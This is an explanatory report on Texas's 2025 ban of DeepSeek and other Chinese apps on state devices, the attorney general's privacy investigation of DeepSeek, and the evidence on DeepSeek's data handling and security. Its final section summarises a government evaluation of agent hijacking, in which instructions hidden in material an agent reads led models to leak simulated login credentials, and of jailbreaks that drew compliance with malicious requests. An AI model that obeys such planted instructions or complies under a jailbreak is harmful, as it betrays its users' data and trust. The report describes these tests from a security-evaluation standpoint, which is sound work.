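# The Texas ban on DeepSeek and other Chinese apps, and the state's investigation of DeepSeek

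## How the device ban works and whom it binds

On 31 January 2025 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, banned six apps with Chinese ties from state government devices. The best known was the chatbot of DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. The others were the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and the share-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. Texas was the first state to restrict DeepSeek in this way, according to the Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices*. The ban covers public equipment and the people who do public work, so other Texans may still use all six apps.

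### DeepSeek and RedNote in January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that owns and finances it. Liang Wenfeng founded both. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models of the time on mathematics and programming. StateScoop's *In first for states, Texas bans DeepSeek, RedNote apps from government-issued devices* recounts that the chatbot gained users fast and upended markets because it seemed to match OpenAI's and Anthropic's at a fraction of the cost.

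People can use DeepSeek's technology in two ways. The DeepSeek app, on a phone or in a web browser, runs on the company's servers, so DeepSeek receives whatever a user types. The company also publishes R1 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers without contact with DeepSeek. A university can keep a copy on a machine with no internet connection.

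RedNote, or Xiaohongshu in Chinese, became popular in the United States because of TikTok's legal troubles. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up the app's US operation by 19 January 2025 or lose distribution in the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and TikTok went offline two days later. President Trump paused enforcement for 75 days on 20 January, but by then millions of users had turned to RedNote as a substitute.

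### From one TikTok order to a list

The ban built on an earlier order against TikTok. On 7 December 2022, Abbott told every state agency to keep the app off government-issued devices because, he said, the Chinese Communist Party could use it to watch Texans. He also told the Department of Public Safety (the state police) and the Department of Information Resources (DIR, the state's technology agency) to work out what to do about employees' own phones.

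The two agencies produced the State of Texas' *Model Security Plan for Prohibited Technologies* (2023), which covered much more than TikTok. The accompanying list of prohibited technologies had 12 software names, including WeChat, Alipay and the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and six hardware makers, including Huawei and the drone maker DJI. The list also covers subsidiaries and affiliates.

The plan requires agencies to restrict access to app stores on state phones, remove any listed app they find, and keep the ability to uninstall software or wipe a phone remotely. Their firewalls must also block the listed services' domains, both in the office and on the virtual private network that staff use from home.

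A separate rule covers personal phones. Employees and contractors may not do state business, including opening a work email, on a phone that has a listed app. Agencies must also mark sensitive locations, including online meetings, where such phones are not allowed. Only the head of an agency can grant an exception, which must be for a law enforcement investigation or another legitimate business use. The agency head must report it to DIR. Each agency writes and enforces its own version of the policy, so details differ between campuses and departments.

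In 2023 the legislature put part of the plan into statute through Senate Bill 1893. The resulting law, the Texas Legislature's *Government Code Chapter 620* (2023), covers fewer products than the plan but binds many more public bodies. It defines "covered applications" as TikTok, any successor service from ByteDance, and any other social media app that the governor names by proclamation. He may name an app if a foreign government could require its provider to hand over private information without substantial due process, or if the app poses a risk similar to TikTok's. State agencies, public universities, courts and political subdivisions such as cities and counties must bar covered applications from devices they own or lease. The chapter allows exceptions only for law enforcement and information security work, and it sets no penalty.

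The last measures before the DeepSeek ban were a set of orders on China in November 2024. *Executive Order GA-47* (Abbott, 2024) directed the state police to act against people who harass Chinese dissidents in Texas on Beijing's behalf. GA-48, issued a day later, stops agencies and public universities from signing new contracts with companies that a "foreign adversary" government owns or controls, or that appear on either of two federal lists of Chinese suppliers. GA-49, issued the same day as GA-48, set up planning and yearly exercises for attacks on infrastructure. A separate directive told agencies to divest from China. None of these orders blocked an app. GA-48 comes closest, but it governs what the state buys, and employees could use DeepSeek's free chatbot without a contract.

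### One announcement, two legal tracks

Governor Abbott took two separate legal actions on the day he announced the ban on six apps, and who must comply depends on the action. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) presented them as a single ban.

In *Proclamation 41-4167* (2025), Abbott named RedNote and Lemon8 as security risks under Chapter 620. His reasons were that both apps collect location, browsing activity and device details such as IP addresses, that the companies behind them are headquartered in China, and that the US Department of Homeland Security interprets China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as requiring companies there to turn over data on request. The ban covers every device that a state body or local government in Texas owns or leases.

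Abbott's proclamation leaves out DeepSeek, although the same reasoning would fit that company, which is also headquartered in China. Chapter 620 covers only social media, and a chatbot without followers or a feed is hard to describe that way. The chapter does not define "social media", so a governor could perhaps try to include DeepSeek.

Second, he ordered the Department of Public Safety and DIR to add all six apps to the prohibited technologies list. DeepSeek and the three brokerage apps are banned from state devices only because they are on that list, although the attorney general separately barred DeepSeek from his own office's devices. The announcement contained a general warning about "data-harvesting AI and social media apps" but no reason specific to DeepSeek.

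It gave none for the brokerages either, though they had drawn suspicion before. Tennessee had barred the same three in June 2024, according to *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network*, from the Office of the Tennessee Governor, so StateScoop's description of Texas as the first state to block "these apps" is too broad. The House Select Committee on the CCP has accused Webull of obscuring its ties to Chinese sister companies.

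The state still publishes separate lists of covered applications and prohibited technologies. Texas Southmost College (2026) reproduces both as they stood on 4 February 2026. The covered applications are TikTok, Lemon8 and RedNote. DeepSeek appears only on the list of prohibited technologies.

### Who has to obey which rule

The table applies the two tracks to four people.

| Person | TikTok, Lemon8 and RedNote | DeepSeek, Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo |
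|---|---|---|
| State agency employee | May not use them on agency devices or networks, or on a personal phone that also serves for work | Same rule, though the agency head can grant an exception |
| City clerk | May not use them on city devices; state law leaves the clerk's own phone alone | No state rule; the city can set its own |
| University researcher | Same as the agency employee | Same rule, though the head of the university can grant an exception |
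| Private citizen | Free to use them | Free to use them |

The rule on personal phones is the part of the ban that restricts agency employees most. According to the University of Texas System's *UTS 200 Prohibited Technology*, it applies at all hours. An employee who reads work email on a phone may not open a listed app on that phone in the evening, or lend the phone to a child who wants to open one. A second phone that is never used for work is exempt, and approving a login through the authentication app Duo does not count as state business. Penalties range from extra training to dismissal.

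On paper, researchers have somewhat more freedom than agency employees to use banned apps. The Texas A&M University System's *Covered Applications and Prohibited Technologies* (2026), a regulation revised on 30 June 2026, allows an exception when a prohibited technology is critical to a research project and an approved plan protects the campus's data and networks. The campus's chief executive must sign personally. Researchers can seek this exception for DeepSeek but not for RedNote, which falls under Chapter 620. That chapter has no research exception, so scholars who study Chinese social media face a stricter rule than those who study Chinese AI.

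The ban applies to students only in part. Texas State University's *Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* lets them keep listed apps on their own devices and use them on the residence hall network, but a student with a campus job may not do that job on a phone that has one of the apps. Private visitors to the campus do not have to delete the apps, but they cannot reach the blocked services through the university's main network.

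Local bodies are most likely to misread the rules for local employees such as the city clerk, as a notice from the Dallas school district shows. Dallas ISD's *Additional apps prohibited on district devices* lists DeepSeek, the brokerage apps and the older entries, and states that Chapter 620 requires the district to ban them all. Chapter 620 does not name school districts, although "political subdivision" ordinarily includes them, and it would require Dallas to block only the three covered applications. The district is free to ban the other apps on its own laptops, but a teacher who read the notice would think that state law forbids DeepSeek in Texas schools.

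### Does the ban cover a downloaded model?

The entry on the state's list is just "DeepSeek", under a heading that covers software, applications and developers. Five days after the order, McLarty (2025), the Texas A&M System's deputy chief information security officer, told its campuses in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* that DIR had not clarified whether the entry included the open-weight model. McLarty presumed that it meant the company and all its products, so the system barred the app, the website and the downloaded model on its own equipment and on personal devices during state business.

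Other institutions vary in how they read the word. Texas A&M University's *Cloud Services and Research* repeated the broad reading to researchers in October 2025 and attributed it to the A&M System, not to the state. The University of Houston System's *Usage of Artificial Intelligence (AI) at UHS* tells staff who want to host their own model to check it against the state list, and gives DeepSeek as its example of a forbidden model. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* lists "DeepSeek (app)", which suggests the narrow reading but doesn't settle the question.

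The text favors the broad reading, since the list covers developers and their affiliates, but that reading fits the ban's purpose less well. Abbott's stated worry was that Chinese apps harvest data, and a copy on a university's own server sends no data to DeepSeek. Washington University in St. Louis, a private university in Missouri that is not bound by the Texas rules, made a similar distinction. Its *Specific guidance on the use of generative AI* found the public service unsafe for non-public information and left local copies for further evaluation.

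### The First Amendment challenge

An earlier lawsuit by professors over the TikTok ban shows how a court would approach a ban of this kind. On 13 July 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, sued on behalf of a coalition of academics and journalists who study technology. According to the institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, the members included faculty at Texas public universities whose research and teaching the ban had compromised. The coalition asked for an exemption from the ban, not an end to it.

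The case depended on which precedents applied. The coalition relied on cases about public employees' speech, under which the government must justify its restrictions more fully. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas treated the state's devices and networks as a "nonpublic forum", meaning government property that the state has not opened to public debate. Restrictions in such a forum need only be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. Pitman found the ban neutral because it applied to all public employees. He found it reasonable because Texas had cited data security and because professors could still use TikTok on their own devices and networks. He responded to the argument that the danger was speculative by saying that the state did not have to wait for harm. He also distinguished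 the Texas rule from Montana's attempt to ban TikTok for everyone, which another federal judge had blocked 11 days earlier.

Pitman dismissed the case on 11 December 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute now marks it as concluded. The institute's director, Jameel Jaffer, objected in a statement that restricting research on a major platform was neither a sensible nor constitutional response to concerns about data collection.

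A professor who brought the same claim over DeepSeek would probably lose in the same court, because the equipment and the security rationale are the same. The professor would also have to sue the university, since Pitman held that the officials who wrote the statewide plan do not enforce it and are immune. But two of the grounds for his ruling are now weaker. Pitman counted the ban's limit to one application in the state's favor, and Texas has since added dozens of names to the wider list. The concern about data flowing to China also hardly applies where a university forbids a downloaded model. It is unclear whether a court would still find that restriction reasonable. The standard is lenient, but a single trial court's decision does not bind other judges.

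### The list after DeepSeek

In June 2025 Texas created a cybersecurity agency, the Texas Cyber Command. In a letter of 20 January, Abbott (2026) put it in charge of identifying new technologies for the list, with support from DIR and the state police. Six days later the governor's office announced 26 additions (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026). The additions followed a threat assessment by the new agency, but the announcement does not give the assessment's findings.

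Many of the additions are DeepSeek's Chinese competitors: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also Z.ai), MiniMax, Baidu, StepFun and Baichuan. The additions also include makers of facial recognition software (SenseTime, Megvii), batteries (CATL, Gotion), televisions (TCL, Hisense) and home routers (TP-Link), as well as the online shops Shein and Temu. By 4 February 2026, the software list had grown from 12 names to 35, and the hardware list from six to 17. The covered applications did not change, so the expansion gave cities, counties and schools no new duties under Chapter 620.

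The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to ARY News' *Texas governor bars state employees from using Shein, Alibaba products*.

Agencies quickly adopted the new names. In *Prohibited Technologies* (2026), dated 23 February, the state transportation department (TxDOT) breaks the list down into individual products, including Moonshot's chatbot Kimi and DeepSeek's AI Assistant, and covers their browser, mobile and desktop versions. It prohibits every product from a listed developer. Stephen F. Austin State University's *Prohibited Technologies & Covered Applications (Texas DIR)* softens the hardware entries by assuring staff that a home router does not by itself cut them off from university systems.

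Similar evidence exists for the 2025 additions. The A&M System announced blocks on the six vendors' domains within days of the order, and UT Austin had its own in place by 27 February 2025. These records of policies and network blocks include no count of violations or exceptions, so they do not show how well employees comply.

The prohibited technologies list rests on the governor's directives, so Abbott could expand it without a vote of the legislature, and a successor could cut it back the same way. Texas has a governor-elect, whose plans for data centers are the subject of TechRadar's *It is not that I hate data centers*, so a cutback is a real possibility. Removing TikTok from Chapter 620, however, would require a new statute.

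House Bill 127, which the legislature passed in 2025, also gives DeepSeek's exclusion a limited basis in statute. It forbids public universities to sign or renew contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software on a separate list. A research security council draws up that list with the state's higher education board, according to the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026). The version in the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* has the same 35 software names as the state's list, including Shein and Temu. Because the law restricts only contracts, a lecturer who opens DeepSeek's free chatbot on a campus computer breaks the governor's rule but not House Bill 127.

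## The attorney general's investigation of DeepSeek

Abbott's ban governs public employees' use of state equipment, but Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, can also act against private companies. He began by barring DeepSeek from all of his own office's devices on 28 January 2025, three days before the governor's order. The Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (2025) cites security concerns and the company's "blatant allegiance to the CCP", including its willingness to censor criticism of the Chinese government.

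In the same release, dated 14 February, Paxton announced an investigation of DeepSeek. Texas was the first state to open one, according to *Chinese app DeepSeek facing privacy investigation in Texas* (Miller, 2025). Paxton said he was looking into the company's privacy practices and its claim that its model rivals the world's best, including OpenAI's o1. He had notified DeepSeek that its platform violates the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), the state's general consumer privacy law. As MediaPost's *Texas AG Demands Info From Google And Apple About DeepSeek* pointed out, he did not say which provision the platform allegedly violated or how.

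### Why Paxton went to the app stores

Paxton also sent Google and Apple civil investigative demands, which an attorney general can use to formally demand documents or answers before any lawsuit. He wanted each company's analysis of the DeepSeek app and the documents DeepSeek had to submit before the two companies offered the app to the public.

The app stores were a practical route to evidence because Google and Apple do business in Texas and are subject to its courts. DeepSeek keeps its records in China, where the Data Security Law forbids companies to give stored data to foreign law enforcement without government approval. Both stores also require developers to declare what data an app collects. Paxton's lawyers could compare DeepSeek's declarations with its privacy policy and with the app's behavior on a phone, and a mismatch would be evidence of deception. But Google and Apple cannot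 see what DeepSeek does with a conversation once it reaches DeepSeek's servers.

### What the privacy law requires

The TDPSA took effect on 1 July 2024. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 541. Consumer Data Protection* applies to anyone who processes or sells personal data and either does business in Texas or makes a product that Texans use, with no minimum number of users. It exempts public bodies, nonprofits, universities, banks, electric utilities and most of the health sector, and it largely exempts small businesses as the US Small Business Administration defines them. The federal definition requires a place of business in the United States, so DeepSeek, which was run from Hangzhou, could hardly use the small-business exemption despite its small staff.

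The privacy law protects Texans only when they act for themselves or their household. It protects a retired teacher who asks DeepSeek about arthritis at home, but not a state employee who pastes a draft memo into it at work. The device ban and the privacy law therefore cover mostly different uses of the app.

The TDPSA requires covered companies to publish a clear privacy notice listing the kinds of data they process, their purposes for processing it, the kinds of data they share and the kinds of third parties that receive it. They may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed, and they must maintain reasonable security.

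The company may process "sensitive" data only with consent. This category includes data that reveal a health diagnosis, religion, ethnic origin, sexuality or immigration status, data from a child known to be under 13, and a person's location to within 1,750 feet. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

Users can ask the company whether it holds data about them, and can get a copy of that data, correct it or have it deleted. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and automated profiling used in important decisions, such as those on loans or jobs. The company has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45. If it refuses a request, it must let the user appeal.

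Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. A Texan whose data DeepSeek mishandled can complain to his office but cannot sue under the act. Enforcement proceeds in this order:

1. With "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has violated the law, the attorney general can issue civil investigative demands.
2. At least 30 days before suing, he must notify the company in writing and identify the specific provisions at issue.
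3. If the company fixes the violation within the 30 days and confirms this in a written statement with supporting documents, he cannot sue over it.
4. If the company continues the violation or breaks its written statement, he can seek a court order to stop it and a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

The act does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted one violation per affected user, the maximum penalty for 10,000 affected Texans would be $75 million.

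Paxton's public announcement lacked the detail that the second step requires, but the notice he sent to DeepSeek may have included it. If so, the 30 days ran out by mid-March 2025, and he has been free to sue since then. If the notice was as general as the announcement, DeepSeek could argue that the 30 days never began.

### Which duties DeepSeek might have breached

The TDPSA does not prohibit storing data abroad, so DeepSeek does not violate it by storing users' data in China, the practice that caused the most alarm. The act does not even require a privacy notice to name the country. Disclosure to the Chinese government would be a stronger basis for a case if DeepSeek's privacy notice had hidden it. The company could still argue that the act lets businesses comply with inquiries from "federal, state, local, or other governmental authorities". A Texas judge might well refuse to read "other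 governmental authorities" as including the Chinese government, but the phrase does not exclude foreign governments.

Paxton would have a better case over sensitive data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their faith and their visa problems, and accepting the terms of use does not count as consent to process that information. DeepSeek would reply that the act allows it to use data to provide a service the user asked for and to do internal research that improves its products. It would have to prove that its use of the data was necessary and proportionate for those purposes. American chatbot companies face the same question, so a ruling against DeepSeek on this point would matter to them too.

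Other possible breaches depend on facts about the app. DeepSeek's privacy policy at the time listed keystroke patterns among the data it collected, and Paxton could ask why a chatbot reasonably needs them. The patterns would count as sensitive biometric data only if DeepSeek used them to identify particular people. In January 2025, security researchers reported an exposed DeepSeek database. That exposure is relevant to the duty to keep data secure, but one lapse does not prove that the company's practices as a whole were unreasonable.

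Omissions from the privacy notice would be the easiest violation to prove, because Paxton would need only the published text. A policy written for users worldwide could easily leave out the appeal process that Texas requires. DeepSeek could correct such an omission simply by editing the policy within the 30 days allowed.

### The claim to rival o1

Paxton is also investigating whether DeepSeek's marketing exaggerated what its model can do, which is a separate question from whether the company protects users' data. He named no statute for this part, but the natural one is the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's older consumer protection law against false, misleading or deceptive business conduct.

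To win, he would have to show that a particular statement was false or misleading when DeepSeek made it. Courts tend to treat vague praise, such as a boast that a product rivals the best, as opinion. Measurable claims are easier to test, and DeepSeek made several. In its January 2025 paper on R1, the company reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reported 71.5% for R1 and 75.7% for o1. Those figures fit a claim of rough parity.

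R1 is an open-weight model, so the state could have run these tests without DeepSeek's help. The app stores' files would add little on this question. Paxton would need evidence that the scores were wrong, or that the chatbot DeepSeek offered to Texans was much weaker than the model it had tested. He has published no evidence of either, and this looks like the weaker of the two inquiries.

### Suing a company in Hangzhou

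Under either law, Paxton would first have to persuade a Texas court that it has jurisdiction over DeepSeek. The TDPSA covers companies whose products Texans use, but the US Constitution also requires that a defendant have deliberately directed its business toward the state. Paxton could point to DeepSeek's Texan account holders, though the company could answer that it offered the same app to everyone and did not target Texas.

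He would then have to serve the company with the lawsuit. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, so the papers would normally go through its Ministry of Justice. That can take many months, and China may refuse a request it considers a threat to its sovereignty.

Collecting a penalty would be harder still. If DeepSeek ignored the case, the court could rule against it by default, but DeepSeek has no known American subsidiary with assets to seize, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an American state's fine. Paxton's most realistic goal would be a court order that led Apple and Google to withdraw the app in Texas, though copies of the open-weight model would remain in use.

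### What followed, and the suits against other companies

The investigation appears to have produced no lawsuit, settlement or announced closure by 5 December 2026, and DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly on the substance. Such investigations can continue or lapse without public notice, so it is unclear whether this one is still open.

Paxton extended the approach to other companies, giving TP-Link, Alibaba, the video editor CapCut and several others 30 days to comply with the TDPSA. His office's undated release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Companies*, cites the DeepSeek investigation as a precedent. The release overstates the law when it says consumers can "opt out of data collection". The statute lets them opt out of advertising, sales and some profiling, but a company may still collect what its service reasonably needs.

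In February 2026, Paxton sued the router maker TP-Link, the online shop Shein, and PDD, the owner of the shopping app Temu, mainly under the DTPA. In the Temu suit, filed on 19 February against PDD and its affiliate WhaleCo, he accused the companies of deceiving customers while covertly harvesting their data and exposing it to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas AG Paxton Files Data Harvesting Suit Against PDD, WhaleCo* (2026). His office said that Temu's app contains "dangerous" functions that a simple online shop does not need. He is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 for each violation that targeted customers aged 65 or older.

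The DTPA has advantages over the TDPSA in a case like this. Its penalties are higher than the TDPSA's $7,500, and it does not give a company 30 days to fix the problem and avoid a suit. Texas also needs to show only that the company misled customers about sending data to China, not that sending it is illegal.

The February defendants are also easier to pursue in court than DeepSeek. WhaleCo is an American company, PDD's shares trade on the Nasdaq in New York, and TP-Link's US business is headquartered in California. That may explain why Paxton sued them and not DeepSeek, though he has not given a reason.

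### Paxton's campaign and his successor

Paxton entered the race for the US Senate in April 2025, two months after he opened the DeepSeek investigation, and made Chinese technology part of his campaign. *Ken Paxton releases data center platform* (Habashy, 2026) reported that in August 2026 he promised to ban such technology from data centers, along with chatbots that endanger children. The pledge concerned federal policy and did not affect the DeepSeek case.

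Paxton's AI enforcement extended beyond Chinese companies. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* describes his use of civil investigative demands in an inquiry into chatbots that posed as therapists. In August 2026, he was one of 15 Republican attorneys general who told OpenAI to preserve documents about a security incident, according to WBAP's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Joins Coalition Pressing OpenAI Over Security Incident* (2026).

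In October, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit, brought under consumer protection law, alleges that OpenAI deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to protect young users (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Paxton asked for a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation (WBAP, 2026, *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims*). The allegations are much more concrete than any he has published about DeepSeek.

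*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) noted that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's Senate campaign. The OpenAI suit is good evidence that Paxton was willing to pursue American AI companies, but weaker evidence that he chose his targets on legal merit alone.

Paxton lost the Senate race on 3 November 2026 to the Democrat James Talarico, and his term as attorney general ends in January. His successor is Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas who defeated the Republican Mayes Middleton. *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026) quotes the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus as saying that an attorney general "has enormous discretion over which cases to pursue".

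Johnson's public remarks suggest reasons he might pursue DeepSeek and reasons he might not. He told Klibanoff (2026), in *Q&A*, that consumer protection is among his most urgent priorities, which makes a privacy case more likely. But he also called some of Paxton's suits against nonprofits and doctors "political stunts." Those suits are among almost two dozen cases that Paxton's office has dropped since the election. Johnson could see the DeepSeek investigation the same way, because its announcement referred to a Communist proxy and did not name a violation. If he wants to sue under the TDPSA, he will have to check whether Paxton's February 2025 notice identified the specific provisions at issue. If it didn't, he would need to send DeepSeek a new notice and wait another 30 days.

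## The security and privacy reasons tested against the evidence

Abbott and Paxton published no technical evidence about DeepSeek when they acted. Their statements combined five claims: that the app sends users' data to China, that Chinese law can force the company to hand it over, that the company serves the Communist Party, that the product is insecure, and that it censors its answers. DeepSeek confirms that it stores data in China, but nobody has publicly documented a case in which it gave a user's data to the Chinese government. Some of the security findings concern only the app, while others also apply to a downloaded model.

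### Where users' data goes

A public employee who asks a chatbot for help may paste in tax records, medical details or a draft contract. The privacy policy in force in January 2025 allowed DeepSeek to collect all of that, along with uploaded files, audio, phone numbers and keystrokes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. The company revised the policy on 14 February, the day Paxton announced his investigation, but still told users that it kept their information on servers in China (DeepSeek, 2025).

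The company has remained at least as open about this, and it now reserves somewhat broader uses of the data. In its policy dated 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it directly collects, processes and stores their data in China, and that it keeps their prompts for as long as they have an account. Other companies in its group may process the data to train foundation models, which the February 2025 version did not list as a purpose for them. DeepSeek asks users not to enter sensitive information, such as details of their health or immigration status. The new policy also mentions a possible right to appeal when the company refuses a request about personal data. The 2025 version did not, so DeepSeek may have removed one of the easier grounds for a Texas lawsuit.

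South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, produced the best evidence of what DeepSeek did with users' data. In April 2025 it found that the company had sent users' prompts and their device and network information to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). That figure looks like 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count many people more than once.

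DeepSeek admitted the transfers but said that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance and that DeepSeek used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. The regulator answered that neither purpose required whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The finding shows that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to another Chinese company unnecessarily, but not that they went any further.

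Italy's regulator, the Garante, moved faster and relied more on documents. It sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website. The regulator's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data and treated storage in China as a breach of the EU's rule on data security. The Garante based its finding of a breach on the privacy policy, not on an inspection of the servers.

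The order was hard to enforce against a company with no European office. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Garante had to look to Italy's communications authority, or to a new law, for a way to block the site. DeepSeek eventually addressed one of the Garante's complaints, that it had no representative in the EU, by naming one in its 2026 policy.

### What Chinese law can compel

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and lets intelligence agencies request that help. Abbott relied on the Department of Homeland Security's broad reading of that duty.

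Some Chinese lawyers read the law more narrowly. The firm Zhong Lun argued in a 2018 opinion, which Huawei submitted to US regulators, that the law does not let agencies order a company to plant backdoors or spy on its customers. It noted that the law also requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of companies and individuals. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such limits mean little if a company cannot enforce them against the state. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise argues that users and companies cannot appeal a Chinese data demand to an independent court.

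Clarke's position is stronger. DeepSeek's servers and management are in China, so it could hardly refuse a serious government demand, whatever the exact scope of the 2017 law. Its policy also allows it to share data with public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. American companies use similar wording, but they can contest a demand before a judge who does not answer to the agency that made it.

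Whether DeepSeek has ever received and obeyed such a demand is a separate matter, and here officials have claimed more than they have shown:

- In House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the committee charged that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC". That describes where the data goes, and DeepSeek does not deny it.
- Representative Josh Gottheimer spoke of "deeply disturbing evidence" that the party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. Inside Global Tech quotes the remark, but it came with no details.
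- In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance network. The official offered no public proof.

None of these statements identifies a request, a transfer or an affected user. The lack of such details is weak evidence of innocence, since the Chinese government would keep an intelligence request secret. Defenders of the ban can also argue that a state need not wait for a leak before protecting its files, and Judge Pitman accepted that argument in the TikTok case.

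### Does DeepSeek act for the party?

Abbott called the banned products "Chinese government-based", and Paxton accused DeepSeek of allegiance to the Communist Party. DeepSeek belongs to a private hedge fund, so its ownership does not support Abbott's description.

The argument that DeepSeek has a closer tie to the Chinese state rests partly on who uses its technology. According to *Red Lines*, Chinese military units have bought systems based on DeepSeek's models, and a university that works with the military has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, describe a DeepSeek-powered system for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so these groups could have used them without its help or knowledge. Military use of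 a model is also weak evidence of whom its developer serves. The same report mentions that American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to select targets in Iran.

Chinese regulation is better evidence of the party's influence. AI services in China must adhere to "core socialist values", and companies must report security flaws in their products to the government before disclosing them publicly. DeepSeek works under the party's rules, which supports a cautious purchasing policy but doesn't show that the company collects Texans' data for the party.

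### Security tests of the app and website

Three American and Canadian security companies examined DeepSeek within weeks of its rise. In January 2025 one of them, the cloud security company Wiz, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, and an outsider could have taken control of it. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported it. Because the database was so easy to find, Wiz thought other people had probably found it too, but it did not show that anyone had copied the data. The exposure is evidence of carelessness, and start-ups in other countries have made the same mistake, but exposed data matters to a state agency whatever the cause.

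NowSecure, which tests mobile software, examined the iPhone app in February 2025. It found that DeepSeek had switched off an Apple safeguard that forces apps to encrypt their connections. The app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so someone on the same network could have read or altered it. When the app did encrypt data, it sometimes used an obsolete method with a key written into the app. NowSecure advised organizations to remove the app. The test is strong evidence about the app in early 2025, but an update could fix all of these faults, so it is weak evidence about the app today.

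The most alarming claim came from Feroot Security, a Canadian company that found disguised code in DeepSeek's web login page. The code could connect to systems run by China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Independent experts who checked the code for the Associated Press confirmed the link. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data reach China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. The code may have an innocent explanation, since Chinese apps often use phone companies to verify users' numbers. The House committee went well beyond these findings when it wrote that Americans' data flows through infrastructure connected to a military company.

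### Security tests of the models

A downloaded model avoids the app's faults but can have others. The main government study, published on 30 September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones.

One set of tests covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In an "agent hijacking" attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming message, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. Some sent out users' login credentials, though only in a simulated environment. When testers used a common technique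 for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release to declare that "American AI dominates", so the study had a political purpose as well as a technical one. But the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason, and other tests support the same conclusion. The gaps matter most to an agency that lets a model read its mail or run programs, and hijacking is a much smaller risk for an employee who uses a chatbot to shorten a memo.

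These results may not hold for DeepSeek's newer models. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it published results on capability and cost but none on security or censorship. Not all Chinese models are easy to hijack. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, which Texas had added to its list in January. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks the agency tried worked on the model. Under attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

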